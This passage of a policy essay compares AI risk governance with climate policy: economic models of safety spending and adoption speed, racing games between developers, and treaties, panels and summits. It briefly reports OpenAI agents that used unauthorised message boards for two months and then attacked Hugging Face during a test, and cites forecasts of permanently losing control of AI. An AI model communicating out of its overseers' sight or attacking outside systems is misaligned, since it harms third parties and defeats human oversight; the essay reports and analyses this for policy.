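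In his model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: how effective the spending is, how large the risk is and how much people value the rest of their lives. Even cautious guesses give a sizeable ratio. If spending 1% more cuts the risk by 0.01%, the risk is 1%, and an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, the product is 1.8%.

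In his main scenario, Jones assumes that the danger arrives in ten years, that money can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable portion. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, or roughly $5 trillion for the United States, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This result assumes that people place no value on future generations. If they care about one future generation the size of the present population, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year.

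Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. If his other main assumptions stay the same, a risk of 0.1% instead of 1% is enough to reduce the amount to zero.

The weakest number is the effectiveness of the spending, because nobody has measured how much safety a billion dollars buys. There may also be too few competent researchers to spend $5 trillion on. Jones says he can't give the exact right number, according to Gilson (2026), but his results support spending far more than the world has so far. Spending on AI safety in 2020 was $50 million, by one estimate. The total has surely grown since then, but 1% of American GDP is about 6,000 times the 2020 figure.

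### How fast to adopt a risky technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply option value to how fast an economy adopts AI. In their model, each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but might cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the industries that switched will be unable to switch back. Society learns about the risk simply by watching, and each year without a disaster makes one look less likely.

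Their example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the industries using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage is one to five times what those industries produce. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best policy is to begin with the industries where AI could do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year.

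If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, even though a better technology is worth more. One reason is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume a disaster would do more damage as the technology improves. The benefits also grow almost as fast as discounting shrinks them, so a few years' delay loses little of their value. The result applies only where a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth. Where it would do less, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

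Companies left to themselves adopt AI too quickly because they ignore the damage that falls on others. A tax could correct this, but it would have to vary by industry. Keeping AI out of the most dangerous uses until a set date, and allowing it everywhere else, is a cruder policy but still an improvement.

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that society can't learn about many harms just by watching, because they appear only when people use a technology widely. Slow adoption therefore also slows learning. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period but has a 30% chance of also doing damage of 4. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average, so a cautious government would refuse. But one period of full use reveals whether AI is harmful, and the country can then stop using it if it is or continue if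 it isn't. With the next period's benefit discounted by 10%, the average gain over the two periods is 0.43.

That works only if the government can undo the adoption. If it can't, the same experiment loses 0.38, and a smaller trial also loses. Each model is therefore sensible for different decisions. A school can try an AI tutor for a year and drop it if pupils learn less. Adopting a system that might escape human control is a bad way to test whether it will, because the government may be unable to undo the adoption if it does.

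Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company can scale up a technology but never scale it back. The company may know more than the regulator about the danger, and it has more to gain from success than society does, or less to lose from failure. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, whatever the company privately knows, no policy does better in the worst case than a cap on how far it can scale up in each period, which the regulator loosens or tightens as evidence arrives.

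The cap on speed works because a company that chooses to go slower than the cap requires has probably learned something bad, and society would also want it to slow down in that case. The cap is also the only policy of this kind that a regulator would still want to keep later, so companies have reason to believe it will last. The theorem supports a flexible cap, but the regulator needs a starting estimate of the danger to calculate its level.

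### What a delay buys

A month's delay in AI may achieve nothing unless somebody uses the time well, whereas leaving a tonne of coal in the ground reduces warming whether or not anyone does useful research in the meantime. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) builds a model around this difference. In the model, a company divides its computing power among its customers, research into more capable AI and research into safety.

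The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judges that AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. It puts the chance of permanently losing control of AI along the way at 75% if development continues at full speed. It also estimates that the leading country could delay for 12 months before a rival caught up.

Gan proposes doing only safety research for those 12 months, then following the original development path. By then the company has four times the computing power, so it can follow that path with an eighth of its machines instead of half and use the rest for safety research. This lowers the risk to 8% if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the forecasters' judgments imply. Customers get nothing for the first two years, and over five years they lose 13% of the value they would have received.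 If the research is less than 57% as productive as those judgments imply, no rule can meet both the 12-month limit and a ceiling on risk close to 1% a month.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can do harm. One proposal, which would reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety, would then raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because dangerous models would stay in use for longer at each stage. A government that plans a slowdown should therefore first try to find out how much safety research helps, which is worth funding even before a slowdown begins.

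### How much risk is tolerable

Economists differ widely on how much risk people should accept in return for AI's benefits. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. People should accept a risk of up to 33% if each doubling of income adds the same amount to their welfare. If extra income loses its value faster than that, the limit drops to 2% or less, because rich people gain little from buying more and would rather stay alive to enjoy what they have. But if AI also halves death rates, that limit rises to 25%.

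Pethokoukis (2025), in *The economics of AI apocalypse*, describes a much stricter calculation by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner. They find that people with a realistic aversion to risk would tolerate a chance of extinction below one in 100,000. Even people who minded risk much less would give up over 90% of their consumption to avoid it. Pethokoukis, who favours rapid technological progress, objects that small changes to unprovable assumptions would change the advice. He adds that AI might help against pandemics and other threats that exist regardless of AI.

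The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, takes a position near the other extreme. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might cure most of what kills them.

Suppose people alive today can expect another 40 years on average without superintelligence, but 1,400 years if it arrives safely and cures ageing. Launching it would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If safe superintelligence would add only 20 years, that chance would have to be below 33%. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety improves, and finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. Very slow progress on safety is generally a reason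 to launch early, since waiting achieves little, unless the danger is so great that it is better never to launch.

These results leave out people not yet born, who would lose the most from extinction. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* said that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems and is almost irrelevant to policy. The reply was that the calculation explores one moral view, which might form part of a better one. That defense is reasonable, but a government shouldn't treat the 97% figure as a policy recommendation.

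The limits in these models range from 0.001% to 97%, mainly because the models value extra income, longer lives and future people differently. Better evidence about AI would therefore not narrow this range much. A government that waits for that evidence will still have to decide how to value these things.

### Whether precaution forbids everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle defeats itself. Every option, including regulation, carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option. He thought people overlook this because they notice some dangers and ignore others. Bostrom applies the same objection to AI with his figure of 170,000 deaths a day.

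In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein still defended a narrower version of precaution for catastrophes, under which governments consider the worst outcome, even when its probability is low or unknown, along with the cost of prevention. Daniel Steel's version requires consistency, meaning that the standard of evidence a government uses to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. For example, if the bare possibility that AI would cause extinction were enough to justify a ban, the bare possibility that AI would prevent an extinction would be enough to rule out that ban. A government can avoid this inconsistency by requiring more than a bare possibility, such as a plausible mechanism and some early signs.

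The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed another limit in 2006. He would let a government concentrate on avoiding the worst outcome only when it has no reliable probabilities, when that outcome is both realistic and unacceptable, and when people would give up little that they care about by taking precautions. On AI, many people accept that reliable probabilities are missing and that the worst outcome is unacceptable, but there is disagreement about whether it is realistic. How much people would give up depends on the measure. A permanent ban might deprive them of cures for major diseases, so Gardiner's rule does not support it. They would give up much less if companies had to test a model for a few months before releasing it, so the rule gives some support to that requirement.

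The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems is somewhere in between. The Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* describes its signatories, who included Acemoglu and Elon Musk, as following the precautionary principle. The benefits lost in six months would have been modest. But no noticeable pause followed, and it is hard to say what one would have achieved, because that would have depended on how well people used the time.

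Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add an argument about liberty in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. The paper sets a higher standard for measures that restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies for what criminals do with their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. They recall that the US government once restricted encryption software for fear that criminals would use it, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. The government later backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

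They prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding attacks. They argue that publicly available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay attackers only briefly, whereas stronger hospital networks and checks on orders of synthetic DNA help wherever an attack comes from. This argument is persuasive about misuse. They also concede that governments have been slow to invest in resilience, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

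The argument fits loss of control less well. When OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face two months later, the company that ran the test was responsible, not a criminal misusing a product. A rule about how companies contain such tests would therefore not punish anyone for somebody else's crime, and it would regulate a danger that had already been observed.

### Measures that make sense at high and low risk

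In their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are useful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. These include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more research on AI's risks and a duty to report serious incidents. They leave out open models, which they favor, because openness could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Licensing doesn't qualify either. It might help contain such a system, but it would concentrate power in a few companies if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

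Incident reporting is probably the clearest case. In terms of the worked example, it makes late action more effective, because a government that learns of trouble sooner can prevent more of it. Suppose a reporting system costs 0.1 and raises the share of harm that late action averts from 20% to 40%. It is worth its cost if the probability of harm exceeds 0.5%, about a tenth of the level needed to justify acting now at a cost of 3. These numbers are again illustrative, but in general a measure that costs a thirtieth as much is justified at a much lower probability of harm.

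Reports would also provide evidence that both sides lack. The public AI Incident Database relies on news stories, so it contains the incidents that journalists heard about and thought interesting. Aviation has a better model. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their own mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them, and they usually escape a penalty if the violation was unintentional. Officials can then identify a dangerous runway before there is a crash. If AI companies reported near misses in the same way and few serious ones turned up, sceptics would have better evidence than they have now.

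California's 2025 law gives the largest developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The deadline helps only if the developer notices the incident. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards for about two months before the attack in July, so a duty to report should come with a duty to monitor.

People who care more about competition with China than about extinction also have reasons to support such measures. CNAS, a security think tank in Washington, argues that the United States will stay ahead only if the federal government gets better at detecting AI risks, adjusting policy quickly and containing serious incidents (CNAS 2025). RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (July 2026) argues that accidents will keep happening in such complex systems, so a country that copes well with them could overtake one that built the best AI first.

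None of this would be enough if the danger were both likely and sudden, because the first serious report might come too late. A government can prepare for that by having stricter rules take effect automatically when certain events are reported or certain new capabilities appear. It can then act within days instead of starting to negotiate, and companies lose very little if the rules are never triggered.

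## Whether climate agreements and institutions fit AI

When one government tightens its AI rules, rivals abroad may not. Climate negotiators have struggled with the same problem for three decades, so people who want an agreement on AI often look to climate treaties and institutions as models. Whether those models suit AI depends first on what each party gains or loses through restraint.

### What each side gains by holding back

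The numbers in these two examples are invented. Suppose the world consists of ten equal countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 5 and produces benefits worth 20, which all ten share equally. A country that acts alone pays 5 and gets back 2, so it loses 3. If all ten act, each pays 5 and receives 20, so it gains 15. But if one country stops while the other nine continue, it pays nothing and gains 18. This is the free-rider problem. Each party benefits from the others' restraint whether or not it restrains itself, so too few parties restrain themselves.

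Now suppose two companies are developing advanced AI. Each gets 5 if both slow down to work on safety, and also 5 if both race, because neither pulls ahead. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Each company that races adds a chance *q* of a disaster in which they each lose 100.

Racing brings a company 10 instead of 5 if its rival slows down, and 5 instead of nothing if its rival races. The gain is 5 either way, and the expected loss from the added risk is 100*q*, so racing is worthwhile only when *q* is below 5%.

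| | *q* = 2% | *q* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 5 each | 5 each |
| One races | 8 for the racer, −2 for the other | 0 for the racer, −10 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | −15 each |

At 2%, the companies have the same problem as the ten countries. Each does better by racing, so both race and end up with 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by slowing down. At 10%, a company that knows the odds will slow down even if its rival does not, so slowing down is no sacrifice and a treaty is hardly needed. Believing that the danger is moderate can be the worst case, because at 4% both companies still race, although each then expects to lose 3.

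Much therefore depends on what developers believe, and expert estimates of the danger vary enormously. Developers may also disagree with each other. If one developer puts *q* at 1% and another puts it at 10%, the first will race while the second slows down, and both will face the risk. People who think the risk is very high are less likely to start an AI company, so the industry may lean towards optimists.

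The example leaves out losses to the public. If the public would also lose 10,000 in a disaster, a company that puts *q* at 1% still gains by racing, while the public loses 100 on average. A government that answers to the public should therefore want restraint at a much lower level of risk than a company would.

Rivalry between governments, however, makes racing more attractive. If winning the race is worth an extra 20 to a country and losing it is worth −20, because the loser's army falls behind, then racing is worthwhile until *q* reaches 25%. A developer may also believe that its own racing makes disaster less likely, since a more careless company would otherwise get there first. Anthropic has given a reason of this kind for building the most advanced models. Anyone who believes this has more reason to go faster when the risk is higher.

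### Two governments, or billions of emitters

Far fewer parties would have to agree on AI than on carbon dioxide. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The two countries also emit around 45% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, but those emissions come from hundreds of millions of households, farms and factories.

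The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated, and no group of companies has ever had as much control over coal. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns.

Having fewer parties makes talks easier to arrange, but it also makes each party harder to replace. In the climate example, if one of the ten countries drops out, the other nine still gain 13 each by continuing together, whereas if one of two AI developers drops out, half the restraint is gone and the developer still holding back is losing. The two governments concerned are also military rivals, and AI, unlike spray cans or cement, can be seen as the key to winning a future war.

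*Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a Financial Times column republished in The Irish Times, describes the historian Niall Ferguson's view that there are two AI races, one among a few companies and one between the United States and China. Washington tolerates the first largely because of the second, so Ferguson thinks a deal with China has to come before any real control of the American companies. The columnist would like the two countries to sign a kind of AI disarmament treaty, but expects that attempts to regulate AI will probably fail. Some controls could come before a deal, however. The United States regulates its nuclear power stations and drug makers without Chinese consent, and a testing rule that delayed companies by a few weeks would not give China the lead. Ferguson's argument is much stronger for a long slowdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes such races as an amplifier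 of every other AI risk, because they lead companies to release systems before testing them properly.

The number of parties is also small only for building the most capable models. Once a model's weights are public, the people who can misuse it are nearly as scattered as the people who burn petrol. Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast*, by three media researchers, describes online communities that combine published models and code and use them in ways nobody planned. Members of one such community, on Reddit, began making pornographic deepfakes in 2017, and governments did not start to respond with laws until 2019.

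### Why the ozone treaty worked and Kyoto did not

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which cut the gases that destroy ozone, is the most successful environmental treaty so far. Formal negotiations took about nine months, and it came into force 16 months after governments signed it. Every country has since joined. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and about eight more to come into force (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*). Even then, it did not bind the largest emitters.

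Ozone was an easier problem in several ways. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont had fought restrictions for years, but in 1986 it supported international limits. It expected to sell substitutes at a higher price than CFCs, which were cheap because anyone could make them.

The treaty also punished countries for staying out. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and later could not buy refrigerators or other products containing CFCs from them. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer customers. From 1990, a fund also rewarded developing countries for joining by paying their extra costs of complying.

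Above all, the United States stood to gain even if it acted alone. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion. The agency put the benefits to the country, mainly from preventing skin cancer deaths, at about $1.4 trillion if no other country joined and $3.6 trillion if the others did. In a 2007 article, Cass Sunstein compared those figures with an economic model's estimates for Kyoto, which put the cost to the United States at $325 billion and the benefit at $12 billion. Economists now put the harm from each tonne of carbon dioxide much higher than that model did, so it probably understated Kyoto's benefit to the United States. But most of the benefit from American cuts would still have gone to other countries, as in the ten-country example.

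Kyoto did little to counter that. It contained no trade measures, and although a country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the following period, it could avoid this by leaving, as Canada announced in 2011 that it would. Before the negotiations finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

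Advanced AI has some of the features of each problem:

| | Ozone | Climate | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the problem | A few chemical companies | Nearly everyone | A few developers, for the leading models |
| Substitutes | Close to market in 1987 | Expensive in 1997, often cheap now | None that experts agree is safe |
| Pressure on outsiders | A ban on trade | Almost none | Possible, through the supply of chips |
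| Gain to a large country acting alone | Large | Small | Disputed |

The last row matters most. If the American and Chinese governments believed that racing would probably end in disaster for their own countries, each would have a reason to hold back, as the United States had with CFCs, and the small number of developers would make that fairly easy. If they think the danger is slight, they face the same incentives as under Kyoto, plus a military rivalry. Both currently act as if the danger is slight, or at least smaller than the danger of losing the race.

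AI is also harder for outsiders to monitor than the gases covered by climate and ozone agreements. In 2018 scientists noticed that the amount of CFC-11, a banned gas, in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected. Within a year they had traced much of the new pollution to eastern China, and emissions then dropped. They needed nobody's permission, because the gas mixes into air that anyone can sample. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a dangerous model or serving customers.

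The Montreal Protocol still has one feature worth copying. Its members can vote to tighten the limits on a gas the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member without another round of ratification. Members used this power repeatedly, and a plan to halve CFC production became a full ban in rich countries by 1996. An AI agreement would need something similar, because any threshold negotiators set would soon be out of date.

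Cihon and colleagues trace the Kyoto Protocol's "targets and timetables" to the Montreal Protocol on ozone, which had taken them from an earlier agreement on air pollution. The same form produced a very different result under Kyoto because the incentives were different. Copying climate institutions for AI could fail to reproduce their results for the same reason.

### An IPCC for AI

In 2018, Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI similar to the IPCC. The United States blocked it at the G7 the next year, and the idea moved to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The idea came up again in 2023, when Afina and Lewis argued that an international agency for AI should draw inspiration from the IPCC. Two bodies now do for AI part of what the IPCC does for climate change.

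The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Britain's AI summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, leads it. The report summarises what researchers know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and the ways to reduce those risks, but doesn't recommend policies. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by a full report by about a hundred experts in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The team also published two short updates in late 2025 because a yearly report was already too slow.

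The newer body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, from more than 2,600 applicants. The panel must write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and may also write briefs on particular subjects. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel cannot set rules, covers only non-military uses of AI and does not need the UN's approval for its findings.

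Leaving out military AI made the panel easier to create, but its scope now excludes much of what drives the AI race between the United States and China.

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who once negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, describes how the panel differs from the IPCC. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, and a full cycle takes six to seven years. The AI panel reports every year, and governments have no say over the text. Governments also could not agree on how the panel should work, so its members had to write their own rules while writing their first report. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, although governments had broadly agreed that the panel must be independent of them.

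IPCC approval is slow and has become harder as climate politics has grown more bitter, but a government that has approved a summary line by line finds it awkward to dismiss the contents later. The UN's AI panel is freer and faster, but governments can ignore it more easily.

The United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointments to the UN's AI panel and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's role, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. In 1988, by contrast, the Reagan administration supported setting up the IPCC, partly because it preferred a panel that governments could control. American officials, who govern most of the computing power the AI panel's report describes, are unlikely to feel bound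 by a body they voted against.

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, after three months of work, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Its main warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's abilities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may get clear evidence too late. Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. United Nations University (2025) supports that choice, arguing that scientific bodies stay credible by keeping assessment separate from regulation.

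Participants in a July 2026 Brookings Institution discussion saw the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report converging on a common list of dangers, including AI help with biological weapons and disruption to jobs (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). This convergence is useful for diplomats but is weak independent confirmation of the dangers, because both groups read the same research and Bengio helps to lead both.

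Speed is the harder problem for any body of this type. The UN panel reported that the length of the software tasks AI agents can do is doubling about every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow roughly three- to sixfold between the panel's first report and its next one, due in May 2027. Over six years, the shortest IPCC cycle, it would grow more than a thousandfold. The attack on Hugging Face came in the same month as the panel's first report, so the panel won't assess it in an annual report until ten months later. Three outside researchers learned a good deal about the attack in six days at OpenAI.

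Requiring consensus can also exclude the most serious AI risks, because they are the most disputed. Ressa said that the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific support, which protects it against charges of alarmism. The IPCC's 2007 range for sea level rise by the 2090s, 18 to 59 centimetres, left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists did not understand it well enough to agree on a number. Readers who saw only that range missed the possibility that worried many glaciologists most. Where an AI panel cannot report a consensus, it could avoid this problem by reporting how far experts disagree, with ranges.

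A yearly consensus report can still give ministers in countries without an AI laboratory the same basic account of AI risk that the American and Chinese governments have, which faster methods can't do. For an incident or a new model, governments need something more like an air-accident investigation, with a small team, a right to see the records and a deadline of weeks.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

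Climate diplomats have met at an annual UN conference since 1995. In Route Fifty, the media researchers argue that this system has kept the world's attention on the problem and given countries a place to argue about who should do what, but has not yet shown that it can cut emissions meaningfully. They recommend a similar system for AI because the climate model copes well with uncertainty, though their account of its record suggests modest expectations for an AI version.

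The AI summits began well. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below a limit they would set themselves.

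Safety then became less of a priority, as the summits' names suggest: the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi a year later. In Paris the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. In Delhi the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as Lokmat Times (2026) reported.

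The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 member states. By the chairs' count, it drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 people (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). The Dialogue has no power to regulate. The United States took part at working level and gave a speech about AI adoption and economic growth.

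The delegates did not agree on what problem they were there to solve. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a review of the official statements by three legal scholars, found that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance based on human rights, while the statement for the large bloc of developing countries did not mention rights at all. The statements also contained little about where governments might deal with AI as a threat to peace. Their recurring theme was access to the technology. The organisers had received over 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group that put building their own capacity first, and most of the other groups put safety first.

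A government with no advanced chips and few engineers has more reason to fear missing out on AI's benefits than to fear a system it could not build. Climate talks have had a similar split from the start, between countries that want emissions to fall and countries that want to grow first. Paying developing countries helped settle that dispute in the ozone negotiations, and giving them access to computing power could do the same for AI.

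Komaitis (2026) complains more broadly in *The Internet Had a North Star* that nobody at the Geneva meeting could name a shared aim for AI. The engineers and governments that built the internet disagreed about censorship and privacy, but they agreed that any network should be able to connect to any other. He also found that the United States and China were reluctant to commit to anything, some leading developers were absent, and participants largely avoided discussing military uses and corporate power to preserve harmony. Avoiding a catastrophe that nobody wants would be an obvious shared aim, but a meeting that largely avoids discussing military AI is badly placed to adopt it.

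Annalena Baerbock, who was then president of the General Assembly, was frank about the limits. She said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", in remarks reported by Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

Geneva did produce a proposal to connect existing efforts, which its supporters call a "Dialogue of Dialogues". Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) accepts that this cannot bind the United States or China, but says it is valuable for helping other countries' rules fit together. Costa Rica suggested a minimum for 2027, including shared terms, comparable categories of risk and incident reports that each country can read. This work is dull but probably worth doing, because if a developer in Brazil and a regulator in Germany record a dangerous failure in the same format, both will notice a pattern sooner.

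The small meetings have so far done more about severe risks than the universal one. Bletchley had a narrow subject and few participants. But most of what Bletchley and Seoul produced was voluntary and depended on an American government that wanted to take part. The Geneva process may not last long either, since the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

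### A Paris Agreement for AI

Unlike a summit, a treaty could in principle give countries obligations. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* considers two climate agreements as models. The Kyoto Protocol's binding targets, which countries negotiated together, probably discouraged some of the biggest polluters from taking part. The Paris Agreement, which lets each country choose its own target, attracted more than 190 parties, but it legally requires them only to submit increasingly ambitious targets, not to meet them. The pressure to comply comes from reputation, but governments hesitate to criticise one another because their own records are also poor.

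The article gives only lukewarm support to copying this for AI. It says the United States and China are probably less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on climate, and that most experts who compare the two problems prefer a body like the IPCC to a treaty. It says a broad agreement would still have some value as a sign that rivals can cooperate, but such signs are fragile. Cihon and colleagues recall that negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that an American president could join without Senate approval. A later president withdrew from it twice.

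The example of the two developers suggests that if both believe *q* is 10%, a Paris-style treaty would mainly help them share evidence, because they would slow down anyway. If both believe it is 2%, pledges would not stop them from racing, because each would still gain 3 by breaking its pledge. A penalty of more than 3 for racing would remove that gain. Montreal's trade ban was a penalty of this kind, but Paris has none.

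For AI, the natural penalty is to cut off the supply of advanced chips to a country that races. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, though to stay ahead rather than to enforce an agreement. The same measure could not easily restrain the United States, because American companies and their allies control most of the supply. China has some leverage too, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which electronics makers need. It restricted exports of them in 2025. A treaty in which each side can hurt the other might hold, but it would resemble an arms control treaty more than the Paris Agreement.

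A half-kept pledge also does more good with carbon than with AI, where a single escaped model may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

One binding treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024. Critics object to its exceptions for private companies and military activities. Those exceptions probably made governments more willing to sign, but they cover most of the places where an AI catastrophe might begin.

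### One institution or many

Governments don't have to choose a single model. They could set up one powerful organisation for AI or leave the subject to many smaller ones. Cihon and colleagues compared these two options using the history of other treaties.

A central body has more influence. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A central body also saves small countries the expense of sending people to dozens of meetings, and it can prevent policies from contradicting each other. For example, the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace CFCs with HFCs, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. No environmental authority could settle the conflict, and governments did not agree to phase HFCs down until 2016.

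But large institutions are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. A central body can also break down or fall under the influence of the industry it oversees, and if it fails in public, it may discredit the idea of having one. Strict rules drive powerful countries away, so a central body has to choose between strict rules and including everyone. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central institution could be worse than none, and that governments should watch whether the scattered efforts were becoming coordinated on their own.

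Six years later the evidence is mixed. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, most of them voluntary, and the Dialogue of Dialogues is an attempt to link them. The most active organising, however, is happening in rival blocs. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. An American-led group called Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories after its June summit. Neither group exists to prevent a catastrophe. Cihon and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that the real problem might be geopolitical, in which case changing the structure of governance would not solve it.

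Their most useful suggestion is to separate out a few subjects on which powerful countries might agree and give each its own small treaty. For severe AI risk, that could mean an agreement among the handful of countries that host the largest data centres or make the chips, covering only the training of the most capable models. Other countries could join later, as they did with the ozone agreement. Job losses, deepfakes and biased software would be left to national law and to the dispersed bodies, which can experiment more freely. The obvious objection is that the agreement would lack legitimacy, because a few rich countries would be deciding about a danger that everyone shares. It would also be hard to negotiate, because the first two members would have to be the United States and China.

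### Lessons that need no treaty

Some lessons from climate policy apply within a single country. The article in Resources, the magazine of the American research institute Resources for the Future, draws four from energy and climate policy. The first is Weitzman's argument from fat tails, from which the author concludes that Congress should write safeguards into law instead of leaving them to company executives.

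The second lesson is that people accept large projects nearby when they have a say and a share of the benefits. Towns often support coal, oil and gas production despite the pollution because it pays wages and royalties and funds schools. A solar farm in Indiana that first met strong opposition now brings in millions of dollars in property taxes and lease payments, and animals graze between the panels. The article cites an estimate that local opposition has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of data-centre investment in the United States. Treating local communities better would speed up construction, so applying this lesson would work against the goal of slowing AI down.

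The third is to save part of the profits for the public. Norway and Alaska have put oil revenue into permanent funds, and the article suggests that the federal government could pay into a similar fund with a tax on AI use or on capital gains. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for such a fund. It would spread the gains if AI makes a few companies extremely rich, but it would also give the government and every citizen with a stake a reason to want those companies to keep growing. Oil states face the same problem. Norway, for example, limits its oil use at home but still looks for new fields to export from.

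The last lesson is to plan support for workers before they lose their jobs. The article proposes insurance that replaces part of a displaced worker's lost wages, wider health coverage and training for growing industries. It also mentions a universal basic income. Climate policy shows the risk of leaving this support until later. In 2018 the French government raised fuel taxes with little help for people who had to drive to work. The "yellow vest" protests followed, and within weeks the government cancelled the next increase.

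## What the comparison does to public opinion and party politics

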